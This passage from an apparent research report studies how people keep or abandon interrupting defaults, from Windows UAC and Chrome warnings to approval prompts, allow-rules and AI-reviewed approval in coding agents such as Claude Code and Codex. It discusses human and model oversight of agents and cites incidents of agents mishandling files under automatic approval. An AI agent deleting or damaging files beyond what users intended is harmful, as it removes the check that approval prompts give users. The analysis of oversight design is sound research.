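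The model also predicts that asking people to choose a search engine when they first install Chrome would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave the average consumer worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would stay with a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and requiring a choice later would lower Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

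These predictions apply to desktop computers, and the participants were better educated than American adults overall. They also took surveys for money, which may have made them more willing to switch for a payment. Even $1 was enough to give Bing 31% of searches during the two-week trial, so a lot of participants can't have felt strongly about which search engine they used. An employee who fears that an agent will delete files may care much more about its autonomy setting than most people care about a search engine.

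Unfamiliarity could still affect autonomy settings in a similar way. A new user who must choose between ask-first and AI-reviewed approval on the first day may pick ask-first because the reviewing model is unfamiliar. An employer could test this by asking staff to choose a setting, letting them try each one for two weeks, and then requiring them to choose again. If many changed their answer, their first choice would have reflected inexperience more than a settled wish to approve every action.

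## How people respond to repeated security prompts

The closest older parallel to an agent's approval request is the security prompt, which interrupts a person's task until they choose whether to continue. Windows, Android and web browsers have all shown these prompts by default, and records of how people answer them go back almost twenty years.

### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista in 2007. Most home computers had a single account with full administrator rights, so any program someone opened could change the whole system. Fathi describes the new arrangement in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on a Microsoft engineering blog. Programs ran with limited rights even when an administrator opened them. If an action needed more rights, such as installing software or turning off the firewall, Windows dimmed the screen and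 asked for approval. Administrators only had to click, while people with standard accounts needed an administrator's password or other credentials.

In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt. (A session lasted from logging on to logging off, or 24 hours at most.) The share fell to a third after Vista's first major update, partly because software companies rewrote programs that had demanded administrator rights unnecessarily. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149, which helped even users who never read a prompt.

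Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008), which drew on 9 million sessions from late 2007, reported that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. This contradicted the editor of the magazine *Maximum PC*, who wrote in March 2008 that most users turned UAC off almost immediately. The percentages are shares of sessions rather than users, and the rise doesn't show that anyone turned UAC back on, since every new Vista computer started with it on.

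The 88% figure is only weak evidence against the idea that people soon abandon a default that interrupts them, because UAC did not interrupt them much. In the earlier worked example of present bias, a user switched only when prompts took up more than 90 seconds a day, and a few clicks every other day take far less time than that. Fathi also admits that the option to disable UAC was hard to find.

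People with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a prompt usually follows something the user has just chosen to do. There is stronger evidence from a laboratory, where only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi does not say how many people took part.

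### Why Microsoft reduced the prompts

While developing Windows 7, Microsoft compared two groups of test users. Half were prompted for every system-level change, as in Vista, and half had a new setting that skipped prompts when users changed Windows' own settings. DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. More than two prompts appeared in 1 of every 6.7 sessions under the old setting and 1 of every 24 under the new one.

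Microsoft found no meaningful difference in malware infections between the groups. This is weak evidence that the extra prompts were useless, because DeVaan does not say how large the groups were and the test counted only infections that Microsoft's security tool had cleaned up.

Microsoft made the quieter setting the default. DeVaan argued that each prompt helps people less as the number of prompts rises, so a default should show only the important ones. Vista had offered only on and off, but Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* lists four settings for Windows 7, which users could reach from the prompt itself. Microsoft also removed duplicate prompts. In Vista, people who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often got a warning from the browser and then another from UAC. According to Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control*, Windows 7 merged the browser's prompts for running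 installers.

Many readers of DeVaan's post objected that, under the new default, a program that was already running could turn UAC off without a prompt. DeVaan replied that malware would first have to get onto the computer, and that UAC was never meant as a complete barrier. The readers reasonably answered that people almost never change their UAC setting, so a prompt for that change would add very few interruptions. How often a prompt appears doesn't determine how much harm it could prevent, so a designer who wants fewer interruptions can still keep the rare prompts that guard against serious harm.

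Microsoft also rewrote the prompts. In tests of new designs, 83% of participants could explain in detail why they were seeing the prompt, compared with 13% in the earlier test. People probably pay more attention in a usability test than at home, but that was presumably true of both tests.

### Android permissions

Early versions of Android asked for approval once, before installing an app. A page listed everything the app could use, such as the internet connection or the contact list, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones.

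In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate how careful they are, so the laboratory study measured attention directly. Participants had to find and install a shopping coupon app, then describe the page they had just passed through. Of the 24 people in this part of the analysis, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 didn't look but knew about them, and 10 didn't know they existed.

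Three of the ten participants who knew about the permissions said without being asked that they used to read them but had stopped. One participant gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, so the warnings did little to help people tell a suspicious app from an ordinary one.

People who read the page did not always understand it. Survey participants answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. About half of all answers included at least one correct option. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

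Android gave users no way to turn off the permission page, so everyone kept this default, but only about one in six people looked at the page.

Android later switched to asking for permission when an app first needs it, and websites ask in much the same way. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) analysed 28 days of records from more than 100 million installations of Chrome on desktop computers. Chrome's permission prompts appear below the address bar without blocking the page. People ignored 43% of them, closed 34% without answering, allowed 15% and denied 9%.

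The answers depended heavily on the request. People who had not clicked or typed on the site in the previous five seconds allowed 9% of requests for their location and 61% of requests for the microphone. When they had just clicked or typed, they allowed 27% of location requests. Someone joining a video call expects a request for the microphone, but a location request from a news site may be a surprise. Harbach also surveyed 25,706 Chrome users straight after a prompt, and most gave at least one sensible reason for what they had done, even when they had ignored or closed it.

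### Browser warnings and their design

A browser also warns people when it cannot confirm that their connection to a website is private. The cause may be an attacker on the network, but it is more often a mistake in the website's setup. People can leave the site or click through the warning.

*A Week to Remember*, by Weinberger and Felt, reports that Firefox users heeded 66% of these warnings in 2013, while Chrome users heeded only 30%. Both groups faced the same kind of problem, so a general human tendency to ignore warnings can't explain the gap. When Google briefly showed a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, Chrome users heeded 44%, which suggests that design accounted for a good part of the difference.

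Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's SSL warning (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They replaced the technical explanation with a short message that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. They made the button for going back bright blue and the link for continuing to the site plain grey text. After Google released the new version, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

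The redesign largely failed at its first aim, helping people understand the warning. In surveys, people understood the source of the threat slightly better from the new text than from the old, but comprehension was low for every browser's text. So many people took the safer option without knowing what it protected them from. A warning that works this way is useful when leaving is nearly always the safe choice. It would help less with a coding agent, where refusing a harmless command also has a downside and the user has to tell harmless commands from harmful ones.

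### How long a browser remembers an answer

Much of the remaining gap between the browsers probably came from how long each one stored a user's decision to click through a warning. Firefox stored it permanently unless the user chose otherwise, which users did 21% of the time. Chrome deleted it when the browser closed, so someone whose office website was badly configured might see the same warning every morning.

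Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six versions that remembered the decision for different lengths of time, and recorded 1.6 million warnings:

| Chrome remembered the decision for | Warnings heeded | Reversals when the same warning returned |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
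| Three months | 75% | 26% |

The last column covers people who had clicked through a warning and saw it again after their stored decision expired. The longer Chrome had stored the decision, the more likely they were to change their minds. Google chose to store decisions for one week, which gave most of the improvement without a large rise in reversals.

Part of the rise in the middle column comes only from counting fewer repeat warnings. Suppose someone visits the faulty office site on five days and clicks through each time, and also leaves one unfamiliar site after a warning. If Chrome discards the decision every night, this person heeds one warning out of six, or 17%. If Chrome keeps it for a week, the same behavior counts as heeding one warning out of two, or 50%. The experiment therefore shows that keeping decisions longer removes pointless warnings, but not that people read the remaining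 ones more carefully.

An allow-rule in a coding agent works like Chrome's stored decision, and it usually does not expire. The reversals suggest that some users would withdraw a rule if the agent asked again a month later. They may not know the rule still applies. In a survey about Chrome's warning, 60% of American respondents said they did not know how long the browser would store their decision.

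### Habituation and false alarms

Habituation is the decline in attention to a repeated prompt or warning. Weinberger and Felt describe an experiment in which Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed a series of security dialogs. Visual processing fell after one exposure and had fallen a great deal after thirteen. Someone using an AI agent could see thirteen prompts before finishing their first task. The experiment did not measure whether people then made worse decisions.

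People can also learn to dismiss warnings because earlier ones were wrong, which psychologists call the false alarm effect. It is easy to confuse with habituation because both lead to faster clicks, but the remedies differ. Changing a prompt's appearance might counter habituation for a while, but it would not help someone who has correctly learned that 99 of the last 100 warnings were mistaken. That person needs a system that asks less often about harmless things.

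A fast click doesn't show whether someone ignored a warning or recognised it and made a reasonable choice. Chrome users clicked through about half of the most common type of connection warning within 1.7 seconds. That is too little time to read a paragraph, but enough to recognise a familiar warning on an office site they know, where clicking through may be the right decision.

### Drivers and lane-departure alerts

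Cars provide cleaner evidence of people switching alerts off, because an inspector can look at the setting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has checked cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. Some had lane systems, which warn drivers who drift out of their lane, steer the car back, or both. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that these systems were on in 51% of 983 vehicles, while other crash-avoidance systems, including those for front collisions, were on in at least 90%.

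The contrast fits the prediction about interruptions well, because it holds among broadly the same drivers. In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) explain that lane alerts go off much more often in normal driving, partly because people change lanes without signalling. They cite annoyance as a primary reason for turning warnings off. However, drivers could turn off most of the lane systems with one button, but not front crash prevention. In the Volvo XC90, where turning off the lane system took several menu steps, 86% of drivers had left it on. The pooled experiments could not settle whether such effort matters.

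By 2023, lane systems were on in 87% of the 2,384 vehicles that Cox and colleagues observed. Since the earlier survey, more cars had come to vibrate the steering wheel or seat instead of beeping, more put the off switch in a menu, and nearly all could steer as well as warn. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox describes the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". The observations can't separate the effects of these two differences, and the two surveys covered different sets of manufacturers. But the rate varied from 56% to 99% between manufacturers and was substantially lower for the two that still relied on visual and audible alerts.

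The same survey found visual speed warnings on in about 70% of vehicles and audible ones on in only 14% of the vehicles that offered them. Many of the drivers without audible alerts may never have turned them on, rather than turning them off because of the noise. IIHS recommends that carmakers deliver cars with speed warnings enabled, which implies that some arrive with them off.

### Three responses that look alike

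A person who receives an interrupting default can keep it and read the prompts, keep it and click through them, or turn it off. Suppose, as an invented example, that three employees each use an agent that makes 1,000 requests, ten of which they would refuse if they understood them. The first employee reads every request and catches eight of the ten:

| Employee | Kept the setting | Requests approved | Unwanted actions stopped |
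|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the prompts | Yes | 99.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Clicks through | Yes | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| Turned prompts off | No | None shown | 0 of 10 |

The first two employees both count as keeping the default, although the second is no better protected than the third. Their approval rates are also nearly the same, because nearly all requests are harmless. Kiro's 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful users who seldom found anything to refuse, or from a group in which many people never read a prompt.

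Other measures work better. Microsoft asked people afterwards why they had seen a prompt, and the Android researchers asked them to describe the page they had just left. Both methods identify people who never looked, but may also misclassify people who read the prompt, decided sensibly and then forgot it. The most direct method is to insert a request that people should refuse and see whether they approve it, as researchers have since done with dangerous commands in coding agents.

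One person can also respond differently to different prompts. A programmer might approve the twentieth test run without looking, then stop at a command that deletes a folder. Chrome users' very different answers to microphone and location requests suggest that many people distinguish between prompts this way. If so, an average across all prompts will understate how carefully people treat the few that matter, provided those few look different from the rest.

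For an employer, clicking through the prompts may be the worst of the three responses. It takes staff time and stops nothing, while the records show a person approving every action. If someone turns the prompts off instead, an administrator can at least see that and respond with a tighter sandbox or AI-reviewed approval.

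## How users of coding agents change ask-first settings

Before August 2026, Claude Code started new users in a mode that asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Kiro also asks first by default, and Codex asks when an action would leave the workspace. Usage records from all three products suggest roughly how often people approved the prompts, reduced their number or turned them off.

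The companies that published these records were also promoting a replacement for manual approval. Anthropic released its August figures in the announcement that made AI-reviewed approval the default. Giri and Raina gave Kiro's figures when they launched a similar option. A week after OpenAI released its version, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) described how the company's staff used Codex. All three companies had a reason to choose figures that made manual approval look tiresome or ineffective, and none gave a retention rate.

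### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. It appeared in February, five weeks before Claude Code offered AI-reviewed approval, so full auto-approve was still the simplest way to stop every prompt. People in their first 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. That share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

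Anthropic also found that more experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

The two trends are consistent because prompts and interruptions can both let a user stop an unwanted command. A user who sees the command in a prompt can refuse it there, but with prompts off has to interrupt the agent while it is working. Anthropic describes this as a change from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

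The change of setting probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions, though. If it did, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns with prompts on and 21% under full auto-approve for interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as full auto-approve grew from 20% to 40% of sessions. (This assumes that sessions have the same number of turns in both settings.) Such a large gap seems unlikely. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests, or notice mistakes sooner.

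Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. A model classified these reasons from the sessions, so the exact shares are uncertain.

An interruption can also come too late. It works well when an agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, because the user can discard the work and redirect the agent. It helps much less when the agent has just deleted a folder, whereas an approval prompt would have appeared before the deletion.

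*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, and the rate was stable over the eight months of data. This is compatible with the rise that Anthropic found, because *SWE-chat* tracked the rate by date, not by each person's experience. Its developers were also early adopters who had chosen to publish their logs.

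The same developers corrected the agent far more often after it had finished. They rejected its work, asked for corrections or reported failures after about 46% of their prompts. So a user who never sees an approval request may still supervise the agent closely at the end of each turn. Some problems got past this supervision. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, automated checks found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it.

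### What users approve and refuse

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans, the outlines the agent can present before it starts work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people approve them by reflex.

The contrast with plans supports this only weakly, because a plan contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes any one of them may reject it to get a revised version. A request to rerun the tests gives the user much less to disagree with. The 39% rejection rate shows that people will refuse an agent's proposal when they have a reason to, but it doesn't measure how many bad commands they approve. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers addresses that question more directly.

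The approval rate may have risen during 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93% in March, and the figure for August was 97%. Allow-rules should have lowered the rate, because they remove the requests that users always approve and leave the more doubtful ones. Habituation could explain the increase, as could models proposing fewer bad commands. Anthropic may also have calculated the two figures differently.

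Kiro's users approved almost the same share of prompts, 97.1%. Since Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls, users refused about one tool call in every 220, or one prompt in roughly 34. Whether that is too much interruption depends on whether a refusal prevents something minor, such as a badly named file, or something serious, such as the loss of a customer database. Giri and Raina don't say what the refused actions would have done.

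### Allow-rules that cover almost everything

Many people who keep an ask-first mode exempt some actions from it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs whatever code it receives. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, in which case about 24% of all active users had a very broad rule.

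UpGuard (2026), a security company, found similar rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub projects. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% any Node command and 2.6% any command in the Bash shell. More than a fifth allowed the command that permanently deletes files. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action, so developers used the rules almost entirely to remove prompts.

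These are shares of files, and one person can have a file for each project. Someone with a broad rule in one of five projects would add one file with the rule and four without. The share of people with such a rule is therefore probably higher than the share of files. The sample may also lean towards less cautious developers, since people normally keep these files out of public projects. UpGuard sells security services, so it has an incentive to stress the danger of broad rules.

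Users may not have chosen how broad their rules were. According to UpGuard, Claude Code can offer to save a rule when someone repeats similar actions, and the suggested rule may cover a command with any arguments. A user who accepts it to stop one annoying prompt may never consider what else it permits. The suggested wording then works much like a default, because users can accept it with one click but have to think to narrow it.

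Rules also tend to accumulate. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command applies permanently to that command in that project, but for file edits it lasts only until the session ends. The share of people with at least one rule can therefore keep rising even if some of them no longer want their rules.

Inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex in full auto-approve, which makes nearly all the other rules ineffective. People who work at an AI company presumably know more than most users about what an agent can do with such permissions.

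### How the figures fit together

The published figures seem to disagree about whether people keep an ask-first default, largely because they count different things:

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 62% had used full auto-approve or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Claude Code users |
| 49.5% had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands | Active command-line users of Claude Code |
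| 25% started in full auto-approve | Interactive Claude Code sessions |
| 13.4% started in full auto-approve | Interactive command-line sessions in Kiro, over one week |
| More than half came from AI-reviewed approval | Tokens that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app |

An invented example shows how most users can loosen something while most sessions still start in another mode. Suppose 100 people use a coding agent for a month:

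| What they did | Users | Sessions | Sessions started in full auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 38 | 380 | 0 |
| Silenced prompts for at least one command | 42 | 420 | 0 |
| Used full auto-approve at least once | 20 | 400 | 300 |
| **Total** | **100** | **1,200** | **300** |

Here 62% of users have loosened the ask-first default in some way, but only 25% of sessions start in full auto-approve. The share of users who have kept the default is 38% if keeping it means still receiving every prompt it would produce, or 80% if it means never having used full auto-approve.

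At most 38% of Claude Code users had neither used full auto-approve nor permanently silenced prompts for a shell command, and some of those may have written allow-rules by hand. Yet three-quarters of sessions started in a mode other than full auto-approve. So the ask-first mode was fairly sticky when the alternative was full auto-approve, but most users did not keep the full set of prompts. Similarly, the US Army's civilian staff stayed in the pension plan but moved away from its default contribution rate.

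The 75% figure overestimates the share of sessions that asked first, because it includes sessions in two other Claude Code modes. One allows file edits without approval, and the other, available to some users from March 2026, uses AI-reviewed approval. On the other hand, some people in full auto-approve may have been working in an isolated container, where Anthropic considers it acceptable, and gone back to prompts elsewhere.

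These records have no comparison group, so they can't measure the default effect either. Some people would have chosen to approve actions whatever the default was. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 22.4% of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests said they refuse blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time.

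OpenAI's figure counts tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and long sessions use far more of them. A small minority of employees could therefore account for most of the tokens. For example, if a fifth of the staff each used ten times as many tokens as their colleagues, they would account for about 70% of the total. The figure still shows that people chose AI review for a large amount of real work soon after it became available, assuming that OpenAI had not preselected it for them.

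Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. Auto mode is the default there, so employees' use of it could reflect preference, inertia or both.

### Do heavy users explain the rise?

Anthropic attributes much of the increase in full auto-approve to steadily growing trust. But the same pattern could appear even if nobody changed their habits, because people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Even someone who signed up on the first eligible day would have had to average nearly five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published its results.

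Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 new users try the agent occasionally and use full auto-approve in 18% of their sessions. The other 100 use the agent all day and choose full auto-approve in 42% of their sessions from the start. The average across all 1,000 starts at about 20%. By session 750 only the heavy users remain, and the average is 42%. A chart of these averages would rise much like Anthropic's, even though no user's behaviour changed.

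*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that the autonomy they granted varied much more between developers than between activities. This is some evidence of lasting differences between people, and it fits the idea that some prefer a freer setting from the beginning. But it doesn't rule out change over time. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

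Heavy users may also do different work. In Anthropic's data from businesses that build their own agents, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a person could move towards full auto-approve because their projects have become larger.

### Better models and growing trust

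Better models could produce the same trend. Users reach their 750th session months after their first, often with a newer model, so comparing users by experience also partly compares older models with newer ones. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Employees may have stepped in less because the agent made fewer mistakes, though they may also have become better at giving it instructions.

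Anthropic has one piece of evidence against a purely technical explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping at each new model release. However, turn length measures how long the agent worked, not how many people turned off prompts. Users might also take weeks to notice that a new model is better, which would smooth out any jump.

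Salerno and colleagues found that 57.0% of the people they surveyed were more willing to approve requests from a tool or company they trusted. The survey also found that 33.6% had, by their own account, become less careful about permission requests over time. They might pay less attention because the agent has proved reliable, or because they are tired of reading the requests.

Trust explains the early figures less well. New users already chose full auto-approve in about a fifth of sessions, before most of them could have had much experience with Claude Code. Some may have already trusted agents after using another one, and others may have started in an isolated container. Someone who fully trusts the agent also has little reason to write allow-rules, since they could turn off every prompt at once. A person who writes rules one command at a time more likely wants fewer prompts but still values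 some of them.

### Signs of annoyance

Users often say that the prompts annoy them. Giri and Raina quote a Kiro customer who was "really tired of approving every single request" and report that many users turned on full auto-approve after enough prompts. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Trębacz and colleagues also report that people at OpenAI switched to full access or wrote broad rules because they were frustrated.

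*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, users had enabled automatic approval. According to the study, they accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. This is evidence that users turn off ask-first settings because the prompts annoy them. The 80 reports don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk of an incident, because nobody knows what share of all sessions used it.

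People who know a subject well may receive more approval prompts per instruction. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the agent took about 12 actions per instruction in expert sessions and about five in novice ones. If it asked before 15.8% of actions, as Kiro did, an expert would see about two prompts per instruction and a novice less than one. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent, but the two are probably somewhat correlated. Annoyance could then be one reason that heavy users prefer a freer setting, so both explanations could be true.

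If annoyance leads people to change ask-first settings, products that interrupt more should see more users switch away from them, but the available figures are not enough to test this. In a sample deployment at OpenAI, 7.2% of Codex's actions would have needed approval, less than half of Kiro's rate. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that some business customers of Cursor, an AI code editor, had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor reports how many people then switched. Anthropic reports how many sessions used full auto-approve, but not how often Claude Code prompted users.

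People's reasons for using full auto-approve are easier to infer when they can also choose AI-reviewed approval, which reduces prompts but has a second model that may block the agent. This setting should attract people who use full auto-approve to avoid prompts, but those who trust the agent completely have little reason to switch to it. At OpenAI, AI-reviewed approval stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than manual approval did, and it soon accounted for most of the desktop app's tokens. This supports the explanation that people use full auto-approve because prompts annoy them, although some of those tokens may have come from people who had been approving actions by hand and would never have used full access.

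Even after users had run 750 sessions, more than half of sessions did not use full auto-approve. By the earlier calculation of when a present-biased person switches, annoyance should also have driven heavy users away from an ask-first mode within days. Allow-rules may explain the difference. If rules for Python and the test command removed 32 of the 40 daily prompts in that example, the remaining eight would take 80 seconds, just under the 90-second threshold for switching, and the user would stay in the ask-first mode.

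## What happened when AI developers changed a default

A change of default helps show what the same people would do under a different default, which the usage records from Claude Code, Kiro and Codex don't show. Social scientists call such a change a natural experiment, because users don't choose when it happens. The evidence is best when a similar group keeps the old default for a while, as when the pension firms changed their rules for new employees only. AI developers seldom keep such a group for long, and they often change the product, its price or its usage limits at about the same time.

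### ChatGPT starts choosing the model

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select one from a menu. Users who didn't choose got GPT-4o, a faster model. With GPT-5, OpenAI made automatic selection the default, using a router that switches to deeper reasoning when needed, according to Fortune (2025).

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on Plus, a paid plan. Willison (2025) concluded from the old figures that few people had used the picker to upgrade from GPT-4o.

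That reading is fair for free users but less clearly so for Plus subscribers, because the figures count people per day. If everyone who ever picked a reasoning model did so on one in five of the days they used ChatGPT, the 7% would represent 35% of Plus subscribers, while the figure for free users would still be under 5%. Some people who never used the picker may also have been happy with quick answers.

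The rise of 17 percentage points among Plus subscribers differs from the default effects in the pension studies because the new default was the router, not a reasoning model. The 24% therefore combines people whom the router sent to a reasoning model with people who selected one themselves. The other 76% had not necessarily rejected reasoning, since the router may have classified their questions as easy. OpenAI could have produced a larger rise by having the router send more questions to a reasoning model.

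Other changes make the comparison less reliable. GPT-5 was new, and people may have tried its reasoning out of curiosity. OpenAI also cut the limits on reasoning and then raised them to 3,000 messages a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. These two changes would have moved the share in opposite directions, so the direction of the error depends on when Altman's figures were current. The router probably still caused most of the rise, because it could give people a reasoning model without their having to select one.

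### OpenAI withdraws automatic selection

After complaints about the launch, OpenAI restored some manual choice the same month. Users could select Auto, Fast or Thinking, though Altman expected most to want Auto. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free and low-cost Go plans. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu.

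OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the aim was to maximise choice. The company also told *Wired* that, according to user feedback, these users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the feature might return once the technology improved. The Decoder points to cost as another likely motive, since reasoning models are more expensive for OpenAI to run. Low use of the old picker can't confirm that people preferred fast answers, because use would also have been low if people had never noticed the picker.

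Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but OpenAI made it less prominent. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a "Configure" menu, where TechRadar found it switched on by default. In June it moved to the general settings, and on 14 September OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for switches made for safety reasons.

The default for free users had gone from a fast model to automatic selection and back, which could have served as a second natural experiment. If daily use of reasoning fell back below 1%, the router had produced nearly all of the increase. If it settled at a higher level, such as 4%, some people had learned to value reasoning and were now selecting it themselves, much as some Afghan employees chose to keep saving after the trial. OpenAI gives no later figure in its release notes. A later figure would also be hard to compare with Altman's, because the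 Instant model has done some light reasoning on harder questions since November 2025.

### A permission setting that most users changed

OpenAI has published one figure for how many people changed a setting that interrupts them. ChatGPT's Health feature, which opened to its first users in January 2026, connects the chatbot to medical records and fitness apps. By 14 September, more than 70% of Health users had chosen to let ChatGPT use this data without asking each time. If asking was the default, as the announcement implies, fewer than 30% of users still had it after at most eight months.

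The contrast between ChatGPT's Health setting and its model picker fits the prediction that people abandon a default sooner when it keeps interrupting them. Most people kept the model picker's default, which doesn't interrupt them. But the Health figure counts people who have made a choice, whereas Altman's figures count use on a single day. People who connect their medical records have also already shown some trust in ChatGPT, and a prompt may have offered them the looser setting directly.

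OpenAI used the 70% figure to justify a new default. New Health connections follow the user's general setting for plugins, which initially allows low-risk actions without asking. More sensitive actions, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data, still require approval. The old default suited fewer than 30% of users, so fewer people should need to switch from the new one. But the people the new default doesn't suit are less likely to notice that they can change it.

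### Claude Code goes from opt-in to opt-out

Claude Code is a more direct test for autonomy settings because Anthropic first offered auto mode, its form of AI-reviewed approval, as an opt-in setting, then made it the default less than five months later.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview for the Team plan, which developers must enable and then select |
| 10 July | General availability |
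| 14 August | Starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By 28 September | Starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans, from version 2.1.283 |
| Late October | Scheduled to become the default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

In March, Anthropic explained that developers working in a terminal had to launch Claude Code with a special option and then cycle through the modes to reach auto mode. In the desktop app and the VS Code extension, they had to change the settings before auto mode appeared in the menu. These steps were easy for a programmer, but only someone who had heard of auto mode would take them.

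Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that the August switch took effect on the planned date. Customers on the Enterprise plan, developers using the Claude API, and people who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft stayed on manual approval longer. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, had already described the broader default by 28 September.

On 7 August, Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the extra tokens that the reviewing model uses. It published safety results in support of the new default too. A rise in the use of auto mode during August could therefore reflect the lower price or the safety results as well as the new default.

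### Who moved and who got a question

On the Pro, Max and Team plans, what happened in August depended on whether a user already had a saved starting mode:

| Saved starting mode | Result | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| None | New sessions start in auto mode | A notice |
| A mode other than auto in the user's own settings | The saved mode stays unless the user agrees to switch | One question |
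| A mode set by a project or an administrator | No change | Nothing |

The users in the top row were notified of the change but didn't have to agree to anything. In a terminal, the notice appeared once, at the top of the first session that started in auto mode. In VS Code, it was a card that stayed until the user dismissed it.

This design treated a missing setting as a lack of preference. But manual approval had been the default, so people who liked it had no reason to save it. Most of the users who were asked whether they wanted to stop approving every command had already saved another setting, such as automatic file edits or full auto-approve. People who were content with manual approval were less likely to be asked.

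The switch also tightened control for some users. Auto mode sets aside any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command, and sends those commands to the reviewing model. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again if the user returns to manual mode. Auto mode therefore added a check for developers who had been running commands without review under a broad rule, and for those who agreed to give up full auto-approve.

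### How the design affects retention

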